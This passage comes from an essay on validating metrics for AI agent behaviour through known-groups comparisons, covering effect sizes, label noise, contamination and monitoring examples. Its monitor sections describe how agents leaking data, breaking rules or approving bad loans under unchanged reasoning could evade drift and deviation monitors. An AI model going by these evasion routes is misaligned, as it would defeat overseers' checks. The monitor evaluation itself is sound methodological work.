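| Share of responses that treat a false statement as true | Plausibility of the statement | 0.401 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.41 (0.25 to 0.55) |
| Share of private strings that leak into the next task | Intensity of the planted leak | 0.072 | 0.110 | 0.261 | 0.15 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
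| How far a marked string travels through the team | Isolation of agents from each other | 0.727 | 0.605 | 0.360 | −0.31 (−0.46 to −0.14) |

All four metrics moved in the direction the researchers expected, although the interval for leakage includes zero. Mazumder and colleagues calculate that the chance of this happening under the null hypothesis is (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625, and conclude that the result supports the validity of each metric independently.

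The 1 in 16 probability is correct for all four metrics together if each moves up or down at random and independently of the others. A single metric that moves at random has a 1 in 2 chance of going the right way, so the joint figure cannot support each metric individually. Independence is also doubtful because the same judge model scored the rule-breaking and false-statement metrics, and any bias in it could push both in the same direction.

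The researchers could have made a stronger case that their results were not due to chance. Every metric put all three levels in the expected order. Three levels can come in six orders, so the probability that four metrics ordering them at random would all be right is 1 in 6⁴, or 1 in 1,296.

However, coin-flipping is an easy null to beat, because bad metrics rarely behave like coins. Suppose the judge wrongly counts some refusals as violations when the agent discusses the forbidden action. Stronger pressure probably makes agents discuss it more, so the scores would rise even if the agents broke the rule no more often. Suppose that metrics with faults like this go the right way 80% of the time, and valid metrics 95% of the time. For simplicity, also suppose that the four metrics are either all valid or all faulty, and that they move independently:

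- All four valid metrics pass with probability 0.95⁴ = 0.81.
- All four coin-flipping metrics pass with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.06.
- All four faulty metrics pass with probability 0.8⁴ = 0.41.

If a metric starts with even odds of being valid, four correct directions raise the probability that it is valid to 0.93 when the alternative is a metric that guesses at random, but only to about 0.67 when the alternative is a set of faulty metrics. A team usually needs the second comparison.

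One way to rule out such faults is to check that each pressure leaves the other metrics unchanged. For example, making a false statement more plausible should not increase the leakage of private strings. Mazumder and colleagues state that the other metrics remained stable. But they report 600 scores from these experiments (50 tasks at three levels for four metrics), so each metric has scores only for its own pressure. Scoring every run on all four metrics would have produced 2,400 scores and allowed readers to check the claim.

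The choice of Llama may also have made the groups easier to tell apart. In the main benchmark, Llama broke rules in 10.1% of turns and Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, another open model, in 0.9%. The same increase in pressure might barely change Qwen's score, which would leave little difference between the groups for the metric to detect.

### Faults that the tester injects

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, report a cleaner separation than any of these. They propose a monitor for AI agents at financial institutions that converts an agent's written reasoning into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor averages the vectors from approved runs, averages those from the latest 100 runs, and computes

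drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

In the simulation, ten undisturbed agents scored between roughly 0.6 and 0.9 times the alarm threshold, and seven agents with injected drift scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the threshold, so there were no false alarms or misses. But the simulation used no language model. The "reasoning" consisted of random vectors from a single seed (the number that fixes a program's random draws), and the researchers created the drift by adding a perpendicular component of size 0.60.

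This outcome was predictable from simple geometry without running the simulation, because the researchers injected a large fault of exactly the kind the formula measures. If the original direction has length 1, adding a perpendicular component of 0.60 gives a cosine of 1/√(1 + 0.36) = 0.86, so the drift is about 0.14. The thresholds ranged from about 0.020 to 0.054, so the expected drift was roughly three to seven times the threshold.

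A real fault may not move the vectors. An agent could start approving bad loans while giving its reasons in the same words as before, and another could change its wording without changing its decisions. Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. A monitor that missed every real fault would still pass their test as long as the formula worked, so passing is little evidence that the monitor would be useful in deployment.

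Failing such a test is much more informative than passing it. The simulation showed that one common way of setting the threshold would wrongly flag about 90% of undisturbed agents in the highest-risk tier, and the researchers corrected the threshold before anyone used the monitor on a real agent. Injected faults are an easy way to find broken metrics, but they cannot show that the remaining metrics detect real faults.

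Even with more realistic records, separation depends on how the tester builds the faults. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a monitor for agents that wander from their assigned task. Some faulty runs matched an acceptable run up to a marked step, then departed from it. With the two larger models tested, the monitor achieved an F1 above 93% on every benchmark. (F1 combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Other faulty runs had no matching acceptable run. In these, the agent might leave part of the task undone, or continue after finishing it, while every step looked consistent. These faults were harder to detect, especially when nothing outside the agent's own account showed whether it had completed the task. Deployed agents do not come with a matching acceptable run, so a team that built only faults with such a match could easily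 overestimate its monitor.

### Writing the prediction down

A team should write down what differences it expects between the groups before anyone compares their scores. Otherwise almost any difference can be taken as evidence that the metric works, as in the study of love toward AI, where differences in both directions counted as support for the scale.

Suppose a company has a judge model that reads the transcript of a coding session and rates the agent's autonomy from 1 to 10. The company plans to review any customer whose monthly average rises by a full point. Its written prediction might look like this:

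| Item | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Definition | Autonomy is the degree to which the agent, without a person, decides how to do the work. Stopping to ask lowers it. |
| Groups | From each of 400 customers, one session that a scheduler started and one that a person started with approval switched on. All sessions come from the same week and the same model version. |
| Labels | The launch log and the settings log, which the judge does not see |
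| Reason to expect a difference | Nobody is present in a scheduled session to choose between options or reject a command. |
| Direction | Scheduled sessions score higher on average. |
| Smallest difference that counts | 1.0 point |
| Result that supports the metric | The whole 95% interval for the gap lies above 1.0. |
| Result that counts against it | The whole interval lies below 1.0. |

The planned use of the metric determines the smallest difference it must show between the groups. Scheduled and supervised sessions should differ in autonomy much more than one customer's sessions differ from month to month. If the average scores of these two groups differ by less than one point, the company has little reason to treat a one-point rise as a sign that a customer's agents have become more autonomous.

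The company also needs enough sessions to tell the outcomes apart. Suppose each group has 400 sessions and its scores have a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company treats the sessions as independent, the standard error of the gap is 2 × √(2/400) = 0.14, and the 95% interval extends about 0.28 either side of the observed gap. A gap of 1.5 gives an interval from 1.22 to 1.78, which supports the metric. A gap of 1.1 gives 0.82 to 1.38, which is inconclusive. A gap of 0.5 gives 0.22 to 0.78, which counts against the metric for this use even though the gap is clearly above zero.

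The real groups could differ in other ways, so the company also constructs its own. It runs the same agent on 60 coding tasks under three sets of instructions: offer options at every step and wait, ask only when the request is ambiguous, or decide everything and report at the end. A scripted user answers any questions. The company predicts that average autonomy will rise in that order, with the third group at least 1.0 point above the first.

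Before the judge reads these transcripts, the company counts in the run log how many decisions the agent referred to the user. If the count does not fall from each set of instructions to the next, the agent did not behave as instructed, and the company declares the test void. Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation for the self-promotion result after the groups had failed to separate. Their explanation is probably right, but a check that a team specifies beforehand is harder to dismiss as an excuse.

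The company should also decide in advance how it will interpret each combination of results:

| Constructed groups | Real groups | What the company will conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Provisionally keep the metric and test other explanations for the gap. |
| Pass | Fail | Either the judge recognises only staged autonomy or the real groups differ less than expected. Ask a sample of customers how closely they supervise each kind of session. |
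| Fail | Pass | The gap between the real groups probably comes from something else, such as format. Do not use the metric. |
| Fail | Fail | Rewrite the rating instructions or abandon the metric. |

An inconclusive result on either test means collecting more cases, up to a limit that the company also sets beforehand.

Finally, the company records the exact version of the judge model and its prompt, since a change to either creates a different metric. It can try out the prompt on a small pilot sample, as long as it leaves those sessions out of the test. If the metric fails and the company improves the prompt, it needs to test the new version on fresh sessions.

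## Computing the separation and judging its size

A gap of 1.76 points between scheduled and supervised coding sessions would be huge if sessions of the same kind rarely differed by more than half a point, and modest if they ranged over most of the ten-point scale. Cohen's d expresses the gap relative to this variation:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / pooled standard deviation

pooled standard deviation = √[((n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₂ − 1)s₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2)]

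Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sessions in the groups, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the scores in each group. If both standard deviations are 2 points, d is 1.76 / 2 = 0.88.

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a random session from one group scores higher than a random session from the other, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three scheduled sessions score 5, 7 and 8, and three supervised ones score 4, 5 and 7. The scheduled session scores higher in six of the nine pairs, ties in two and scores lower in one, so the AUC is (6 + 1) / 9 = 0.78.

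If scores in both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, each measure can be calculated from the other. The difference between two random sessions, one from each group, then averages d standard deviations and has a spread of √2 standard deviations. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

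| d | AUC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 2.5 | 0.96 |

Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, but at 0.88 the supervised session still scores higher in about 27% of pairs.

The two measures can disagree when scores are very skewed. A few coding turns of 45 minutes can inflate the standard deviation of turn length so much that d is small, even if most turns in one group are longer than most in the other. Taking logarithms would change d but not the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. But once every score in one group exceeds every score in the other, the AUC stays at 1 however much further apart the groups move. Both measures are worth reporting, along with the gap in points, since the company's rule for reviewing customers is in points.

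### Why a p-value says little

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups did not really differ. With n sessions in each group, the standard error of a small d is about √(2/n), which is 0.0032 when n is 200,000. A d of 0.01 is more than three standard errors from zero, and its p-value is about 0.002. But on the autonomy scale this is a gap of 0.02 points, and the AUC is 0.503. A judge that gave slightly higher scores to transcripts with longer file names could produce a gap that small. Conversely, with only eight sessions in each group, a d of 0.88 has a p-value of about 0.10.

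COSMIN is a checklist for judging studies of health questionnaires, developed through a consensus process involving 43 experts. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) advises investigators to state beforehand which group should score higher and by how much. For example, they could predict that people off work with back pain will report more disability than people working with back pain, and preferably name the smallest difference that would matter. The panel recommended leaving p-values out of these predictions, because significance depends on the number of people in each group.

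This advice comes from expert judgement, and Mokkink and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for such standards. The panel also failed to agree on how to find the smallest change that matters to patients, so anyone who follows the advice has to justify their own minimum. The coding-agent company's minimum of 1.0 point is a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 2 points. A confidence interval is enough to check the gap against the minimum, and it also shows whether chance could explain the gap.

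### Many sessions from few accounts

The usual standard error assumes that sessions are independent, but sessions from one account share users, prompts and codebases, so their scores tend to be alike. The intra-account correlation, ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is the correlation between two sessions from the same account, or equivalently the share of the variation in scores that lies between accounts. If N sessions come from accounts with m sessions each, the average score is only as precise as an average over this many independent sessions:

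effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 20,000 sessions, 20 from each of 1,000 accounts, and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7. The effective number of sessions is about 2,985, and confidence intervals should be √6.7, or about 2.6, times as wide as the naive ones.

Collecting more sessions from the same accounts barely helps. With 200 sessions per account, the company would have 200,000 sessions but an effective number of only about 3,295. Spreading the original 20,000 sessions over 2,000 accounts would raise the effective number to about 5,405.

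This formula applies when all of an account's sessions are in the same group, such as when the groups are customers on different plans. In the company's planned test, however, each of 400 customers contributes one scheduled and one supervised session, so subtracting one score from the other removes whatever raises both. If the two scores correlate at 0.3, the standard error of the gap is 2 × √(2 × 0.7 / 400) = 0.118 points, compared with 0.141 for independent sessions. A gap of 1.25 points then has a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.48, which just meets the company's requirement that the whole interval lie above 1.0. Treating the sessions as independent would give 0.97 to 1.53, which is inconclusive.

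Real accounts vary greatly in size, and a few large ones can dominate an average. A bootstrap gives an interval that accounts for this without a formula. The company draws whole accounts at random with replacement until it has as many as it started with, recomputes d or the AUC, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. If several accounts belong to one customer and use the same prompts, the company should draw whole customers instead.

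### Cases in the wrong group

Suppose the company sorts sessions by their approval setting. In 20% of the sessions labelled unattended, someone was in fact watching the agent, and in 10% of those labelled supervised, the user approved everything without reading it. Write U for the average score of sessions that were really unattended and S for the average of those that were really supervised. If the misplaced sessions are typical of the group they belong in, then

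observed gap = (0.8U + 0.2S) − (0.1U + 0.9S) = 0.7(U − S)

In general, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − α − β, where α and β are the shares of the two labelled groups that belong in the other. Lamy, Zhong and colleagues prove a version of this in *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019), for algorithms that must treat groups such as men and women alike when records of group membership contain errors. If α + β equals 1, the labels contain no information about the groups.

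The AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so a true AUC of 0.73 becomes 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.66. This follows from a result that *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves for training classifiers. Cohen's d shrinks slightly more than the gap, from 0.88 to about 0.59, because mixing the groups also widens the spread of scores within each.

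The error rates in this formula are the shares of each labelled group that truly belong to the other group, as *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) sets out. They can be very different from the chance of mislabelling a case, which is easy to use by mistake. Suppose 1,000 sessions are unattended and 9,000 are supervised, and the log mislabels 10% of each. The group labelled unattended then contains 900 correct sessions and 900 wrong ones, so α is 0.5. In the group labelled supervised, 100 of 8,200 sessions are wrong, so β is about 0.01. The observed gap is therefore only about 0.49 of the true one.

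The company can estimate α and β by surveying the owners of a random sample of sessions from each labelled group, then divide the observed gap by the factor. With a factor of 0.7, an observed gap of 1.05 points would become 1.05 / 0.7 = 1.5 points. If the survey only narrows the factor to between 0.6 and 0.8, the corrected gap could be from about 1.3 to 1.75 points.

This correction is too large if most of the misplaced sessions are borderline ones with middling scores, because misplacing those reduces the gap less than misplacing typical sessions would. Dividing by 0.7 also enlarges any part of the gap that comes from a nuisance variable such as session length, so the correction doesn't help show that the metric is valid when the cause of the gap is in doubt.

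### Comparing the extremes

Sometimes the fact that divides the cases is a matter of degree, and the tester has to choose where to cut. Suppose the company ranks customers by the share of their sessions that run at night, when people are less likely to be watching. This share correlates at 0.3 with the customer's average autonomy score, and both are roughly normal. If the company compares the top fraction p of customers with the bottom fraction p, then

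gap in overall standard deviations = 2 × 0.3 × h / p

where h is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut. The 40% cut in the table is the one used in a study of a social network of AI agents that a later section examines.

| Customers compared | Gap in share of night sessions (overall SDs) | Gap in autonomy score (overall SDs) | Cohen's d | AUC (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below the median | 1.60 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
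| Top and bottom 40% | 1.93 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Top and bottom 10% | 3.51 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 0.78 |

The metric and the customers are the same in every row, yet d more than doubles between the first row and the last. The value of d is slightly larger than the gap measured in overall standard deviations because scores vary a little less within each group than across all customers.

Psychologists have compared extreme groups since at least 1900, when Alfred Binet, an early designer of intelligence tests, published a study of the five most and six least intelligent children in a class of 32. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues (2005) describe this example in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* and find that the method almost always inflates standardised measures such as d. They accept that it is legitimate when measurement is expensive. If a company can afford to have a judge model score only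 200 customers' transcripts, choosing customers from the extremes makes it more likely to detect a relationship. This advantage applies only for a fixed number of scored cases, so a company that has already scored every customer gains no power by discarding the middle.

Preacher and colleagues recommend using the full range of data, or reporting a raw regression slope, the change in the score for each unit of the grouping variable. In the table, dividing the gap in autonomy by the gap in night sessions gives 0.30 in every row, so the slope does not depend on where the groups are cut. Preacher and colleagues also point out that comparing extreme groups can hide a nonlinear relationship. A metric could separate the top and bottom 10% of customers but fail to order the 80% in between, which would make it useless for monitoring most of them.

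Splitting at the median keeps every customer but treats one just above the median the same as one at the top. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) list this loss of information about individual differences among the problems with turning a continuous variable into two groups. If the company has the full ranking, it can report the correlation of 0.3 and plot the scores instead.

### Reporting only the successes

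A team with five candidate metrics and four pairs of groups can make 20 comparisons. Suppose none of the metrics is affected by anything that differs between the groups. Each comparison still has a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05, so if the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one such p-value is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here giving 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%.

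Choosing the largest estimate also tends to overstate the true separation. If the true d is 0.2 in all 20 comparisons and each group has 100 sessions, the standard error is about 0.14. The largest of the 20 estimates will then average about 0.46, more than twice the true value.

Larger samples reduce this exaggeration, but neither larger samples nor the Bonferroni correction helps when invalid metrics pass because of a nuisance. In the earlier figures, valid metrics pass a two-group test 90% of the time and invalid ones pass 60% of the time. Suppose the team tries one metric on four pairs of groups, the results are independent, and the metric has a 50% chance of being valid before any testing.

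| Result | Chance if valid | Chance if invalid | Probability of validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the only test tried | 90% | 60% | 0.60 |
| Passes at least one of four | 99.99% | 97% | 0.51 |
| Passes exactly three of four | 29% | 35% | 0.46 |
| Passes all four | 66% | 13% | 0.84 |

If a team reports one success and omits the other three tests, readers will think the probability that the metric is valid has risen to 0.60. A reader who knew that the team would report any success it found should raise it only to 0.51. An invalid metric is slightly more likely than a valid one to pass exactly three tests out of four, so the full results can lower the odds of validity even when the metric passes most tests.

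Reviewers of health questionnaires count failures as well as successes. For example, *Measuring carer quality of life in Duchenne muscular dystrophy*, a review of questionnaires for carers of patients with a muscle-wasting disease, follows a COSMIN rule that at least 75% of results should agree with hypotheses set in advance. This is much better than reporting only the successes, but three correct predictions out of four would satisfy the rule, and in the table that result is weak evidence against the metric. However, the reviewers based their hypotheses on the expected size of the effect, and an invalid metric is less likely to match a predicted size than a predicted direction.

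A team that tries several versions of a metric should report every comparison it made, not just the test of the final version on fresh sessions.

### Why separating groups does not identify individuals

Suppose the company now wants to use the autonomy score to find unattended sessions in another product, where the logs do not record whether anyone was watching. It assumes that d is still 0.88 and sets a threshold that 10% of supervised sessions exceed. This threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the supervised average and therefore 0.40 above the unattended average, so about 34% of unattended sessions exceed it. If 1% of sessions are unattended, the company can expect these results from 10,000 sessions:

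| | Unattended | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34 | 990 |
| Not flagged | 66 | 8,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 |

Only 34 of the 1,024 flags, or about 3%, are correct. This share is called the precision, or the positive predictive value in medicine. The company would also miss two-thirds of the unattended sessions.

The known-groups test could easily hide this problem. If the company tested the threshold on equal numbers of unattended and supervised sessions, 34 / (34 + 10), or about 77%, of its flags would be right. That figure depends on the company having made the groups equal. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a guide to reading medical studies, warns that sampling people with and without a disease separately can't show how likely a person is to have it, before or after the test.

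Raising the threshold does not help much. If only 1% of supervised sessions exceed the threshold, about 7% of the flags are correct, but the company catches only about 7% of unattended sessions. To catch half of the unattended sessions with half of its flags correct, the company would need a d of about 2.6 (an AUC of about 0.97).

Group averages are much easier to tell apart than individual sessions. With 400 independent sessions in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.07, so a d of 0.88 is roughly twelve standard errors from zero. The same metric could therefore reliably compare two groups even if most of the sessions it flags are false positives.

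Even these figures may be too optimistic, because scheduled jobs and sessions with every action approved are unusually clear cases. In many ordinary sessions, someone glances at the agent's work from time to time. If d is only 0.5 for the sessions the company has to classify, a threshold with the same 10% false-alarm rate catches about 22% of unattended sessions, and only about 2% of flags are correct.

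Medical researchers call this variation in a test's performance between populations the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein observed in 1978 that a study with too narrow a range of people with or without the disease can misrepresent how a diagnostic test performs in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates this with a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, the test detects 97% of infections and correctly clears 97% of the other patients. In a second study, of the general population, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, the first study's figures imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time, and the second study's imply only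 50%.

Real tests can vary this much too. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease that had a positive likelihood ratio of 17.0 in patients with lower blood pressure and 3.8 in those with higher. This ratio is the chance of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the chance in people without it. If a fifth of the patients in each group had the disease, a positive result would be correct about 81% of the time in the first group and 49% in the second.

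Usher-Smith and colleagues recommend evaluating a test in the population where it will be used. For the autonomy metric, the company could draw 300 flagged sessions at random from ordinary use and ask their owners whether anyone was supervising. If ten were unattended, the estimated precision would be about 3%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 6%. That interval would be narrow enough to reject the metric as a way of flagging individual sessions, and the company would not need to find out how many unattended sessions the metric had missed.

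## Ruling out other explanations for a separation

Cohen's d and the AUC measure how far apart two groups' scores are, whatever the cause. Even a large d with a narrow confidence interval could come entirely from γ, the direct effect of group membership.

An invalid metric can pass a known-groups test because it tracks a nuisance, which is a property other than the construct that differs between the groups. It can also pass through criterion contamination, where the group labels and the scores come from the same evidence. Or the rater may identify a case's group and assign the score expected for that group. These faults need different checks, and one metric can have all of them.

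### Nuisances and matching

Suppose the coding-agent company's judge model gives every short transcript a 3 and every long one a 5, however autonomous the agent was. Among scheduled sessions 80% are long, and among supervised sessions 20% are. The average scores are then:

| | Scheduled | Supervised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long transcripts | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Short transcripts | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
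| All transcripts | 4.6 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The overall gap exceeds the company's minimum of 1.0 point, so with enough sessions this metric would pass. But the gap disappears when the company matches sessions by length, comparing long scheduled sessions only with long supervised ones, and short with short.

A perfect metric could produce the same table. This would happen if an agent working independently always produced a long transcript, a closely directed agent always produced a short one, and the judge correctly gave them 5 and 3. Matching on length would then remove the real difference in autonomy, because length is a consequence of it. It is safer to match on facts settled before the agent started work, such as the user's request, the programming language and the size of the codebase. To test whether length itself affects the score, the company can pad some transcripts with tool output that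 contains no decisions and rescore them.

A nuisance variable can also hide a real difference. In the *Economic Index report*, Anthropic found that Claude's rated success is lower on tasks that would take a human longer. If experienced users bring harder tasks, their sessions may succeed no more often than beginners' sessions, even if experience helps on any given task. Here γ is negative, and matching on difficulty would widen the gap.

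Sometimes the nuisance comes from the question the judge answers. *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) describes a model judge that estimates how long the work in a transcript would have taken an experienced software engineer. People usually do tasks they specialise in, so they would have needed less time than the judge estimates. Suppose a task takes an hour with the agent but would take a typical experienced engineer four hours without it, and a specialist two. The judge's estimate implies a fourfold speedup for both, although the specialist's was only twofold. Comparing specialists with generalists would therefore miss a real difference. Matching on the task would not help, because the error occurs even when both do the same task.

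### Expertise and success in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is a much larger example of the difficulty. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read and rated the transcripts.

One rating measured the user's expertise at the task, on five levels from novice to expert. The model based this rating on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert by specifying exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script had to enforce.

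The model also judged whether users achieved their goals. A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged it successful and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to the code) that matched the work. Another rating recorded evidence of trouble, including errors, retries and users pushing back on the output. Anthropic excluded the roughly 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

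The success rates below compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, from users in the same broad type of occupation.

| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

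Claude also did more work per prompt for users with more apparent expertise. In typical novice sessions, a prompt led to about 5 actions by Claude and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions.

Anthropic presents these results as findings about users and concludes that knowledge of the problem matters more than coding training. The results could equally serve as a known-groups test of the success rating, since people who understand a task should get better results from an agent. Both uses depend on the expertise label being independent of the success rating.

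### When label and score share a transcript

The same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so some of the difference in success between expertise levels could come from the rating method. The overlap is clearest in verification. What users ask Claude to verify is one of the cues for expertise, so asking it to run the tests may raise a user's expertise rating. If the tests pass, the transcript also contains the hard evidence required for verified success. A session that produced equally good code without a request for tests would be less likely to count as a verified success.

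Invented numbers show how large this effect could be. Suppose that real expertise has no influence on success, and that half of all sessions include a request for tests. The model rates the user intermediate or higher in 80% of sessions with a request and 50% of those without. The session reaches verified success 40% of the time with a request and 15% of the time without. Then

verified success, rated intermediate or higher = (0.40 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.15) / 0.65 = 30%

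verified success, rated lower = (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.15) / 0.35 = 22%

One shared cue has created a gap of 8 points between groups that don't differ in their real chance of success.

The cue of who corrects whom is harder to interpret. When Claude corrects a user's mistaken idea, the expertise rating should fall, and the same mistake may lead the model to rate the session as unsuccessful. When a user corrects Claude, the expertise rating should rise, but the correction may also count as pushback, which is evidence of failure. The first effect could exaggerate the difference in success, and the second could partly conceal it. A model that reads the whole session may also rate a user's directions as precise because they worked.

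Verification cannot easily explain the whole gap, however. Novice-rated sessions also do worse on at least partial success, which requires no hard evidence. The odds of verified success are between 2.2 and 2.8 times as high for users rated intermediate or above as for novices, and the odds of at least partial success are about three times as high. If the gap came mainly from users asking for tests, it should be smaller for at least partial success. But a model still judges partial success, and its input shows how knowledgeable the user sounds.

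Anthropic's *Economic Index report* used a similar design. Claude rated the user's skills, the autonomy it had been given and its own success, all from the same transcripts. Correlations between any of those ratings raise the same concern.

Contamination is easiest to notice when it produces a result that nobody wanted. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students and grouped them by how they relied on AI. The "strategic" users, the most deliberate and critical group, scored lowest on every outcome measure. Hossain attributed this to questions of the form "I use generative AI tools to achieve X", on which students who restrict their use of AI score low however well they write. Interviews supported this explanation, but the outcomes were self-reported, so the study does not show that strategic users write better. If these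 students had scored highest, as a reader might have hoped, the wording of the questions would probably have received less scrutiny.

The best remedy is to take the label and the score from separate records. Anthropic could ask a random sample of users, before they start, how well they know the subject. This would not require anything like 400,000 answers. With 1,000 sessions in each group and success rates of 15% and 30%, the standard error of the gap is

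√(0.15 × 0.85 / 1,000 + 0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000) = 1.8 percentage points

which would show clearly whether a gap of 15 points had survived the change of label. Some people misjudge their own knowledge, so the gap would probably shrink somewhat even if the original finding were correct.

A company that owns the code could measure success separately too, by checking whether a change is still in use a month later. Anthropic cannot see this, and acknowledges that it doesn't know whether users keep the code. An easier but weaker option is to split the transcript, so that one model rates expertise from the opening message alone and another judges success from the later work and a neutral summary of the goal. The expertise rating would then no longer depend on who corrects whom, but a request for tests in the opening message would still affect both ratings.

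Another option is to keep the results and narrow the claim. If "expertise" means only how expert a user's behaviour looks in the session, the study shows that sessions with precise directions and sensible checks more often end well. That finding is useful and needs no separate label. Anthropic's conclusion is closer to the claim that a person who knows more about accounting will do better, which this finding does not establish.

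### What the study's checks cover

Anthropic compared its ratings with telemetry, the data that Claude Code records automatically, such as whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did change code, which supports the labels for the kind of work. This evidence would be stronger alongside the share of other sessions that changed code, because the label would not be very informative if that share were 80%.

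The telemetry is much less useful for the ratings behind the main finding:

| Measure | What telemetry can support | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Whether the session changed code | Whether the user was building something new or fixing a fault |
| Actions per prompt | The count itself, which comes from the structure of the session | Whether a higher count means that Claude was more independent |
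| Success | Whether there was any code that could have succeeded | Whether the code did what the user wanted |
| Expertise | Nothing directly | Whether the user understood the subject |

Anthropic also reports that its classifiers track telemetry in the expected directions. For expertise, an obvious expectation is that experts' prompts trigger more actions. But that relationship is also one of the study's findings about experts. It cannot both validate the expertise rating and count as a discovery made with that rating, unless there is some other reason to expect it.

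A second check compared the classifiers with a strong reference model, which agreed with them on the majority of sessions. A majority could be barely more than half, and some of the agreement could be due to chance. More importantly, a better model given the same transcript could also credit the request for tests twice. Agreement shows that the ratings are not peculiar to Sonnet 4.6, but it does not test for contamination.

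The regression controls are more informative. Experts got 12 actions per prompt and novices 5, a ratio of 2.4. After controlling for the kind of work, task value, month, occupation and model family, each additional level of expertise went with 9% more actions. If the increase is the same at each of the four steps from novice to expert, the ratio becomes

1.09⁴ = 1.41

For words of output, the ratio falls from 5.3 to 1.63 (1.13⁴). Differences in tasks, users and models therefore seem to account for much of the raw gap, but a clear relationship remains. The smaller figures may be too small, because experts may get more done per prompt partly by taking on more valuable tasks. If so, controlling for value removes some of the effect of expertise.

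One weakness of the controls is that a model inferred several of them from the same transcripts. It estimated task value, for instance, by rough comparison with prices in freelance job postings. If these estimates are often wrong, sessions that look equally demanding will still differ in difficulty, and the regression will leave some of that difference in the gap. Anthropic says the controls only partially address the worry that experts choose different tasks.

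A nuisance factor can enter through the definition of success. Anthropic found that, among sessions that produced code, people in management had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Managers may be good at directing an agent, but Anthropic suggests they may also be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they asked for, which counts as evidence of success. Confirming more often would raise their measured success rate without improving the work.

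The wider comparison of occupations fits this concern. Users in software-related occupations reached verified success in 34% of code-producing sessions, compared with 29% for everyone else, but the looser measure of partial success was nearly the same for both groups, at 89% and 88%. Some of the five-point gap may therefore reflect how often people leave evidence of success in the transcript. Software engineers may also finish more of the tasks that others complete only in part.

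Human raters might settle some of these questions, but Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Its privacy rules also prevented researchers from reading individual transcripts. Raters could more easily answer narrow questions, such as whether the user asked for a test, about public sessions like those in the dataset Anthropic used for many of its published examples. Researchers could then check whether the gap in success remains among sessions where nobody asked for a test.

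### A rater that recognises the group

Even when the group labels come from a separate record, a judge model may infer a session's group from the transcript. A scheduler's name at the start suggests that the agent worked alone, so the judge may give it a high autonomy score regardless of what it did. Similarly, if a user mentions fifteen years in tax law, the judge may be more likely to rate an ambiguous session as successful.

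The company can measure this by giving the judge false information. It takes transcripts from both groups, removes the original opening line, and adds one stating that the session was either scheduled or supervised. The judge scores every transcript with both openings, in separate runs. Suppose the averages are:

| True group | Opening line states "supervised" | Opening line states "scheduled" |
|---|---|---|
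| Supervised | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| Scheduled | 5.1 | 5.4 |

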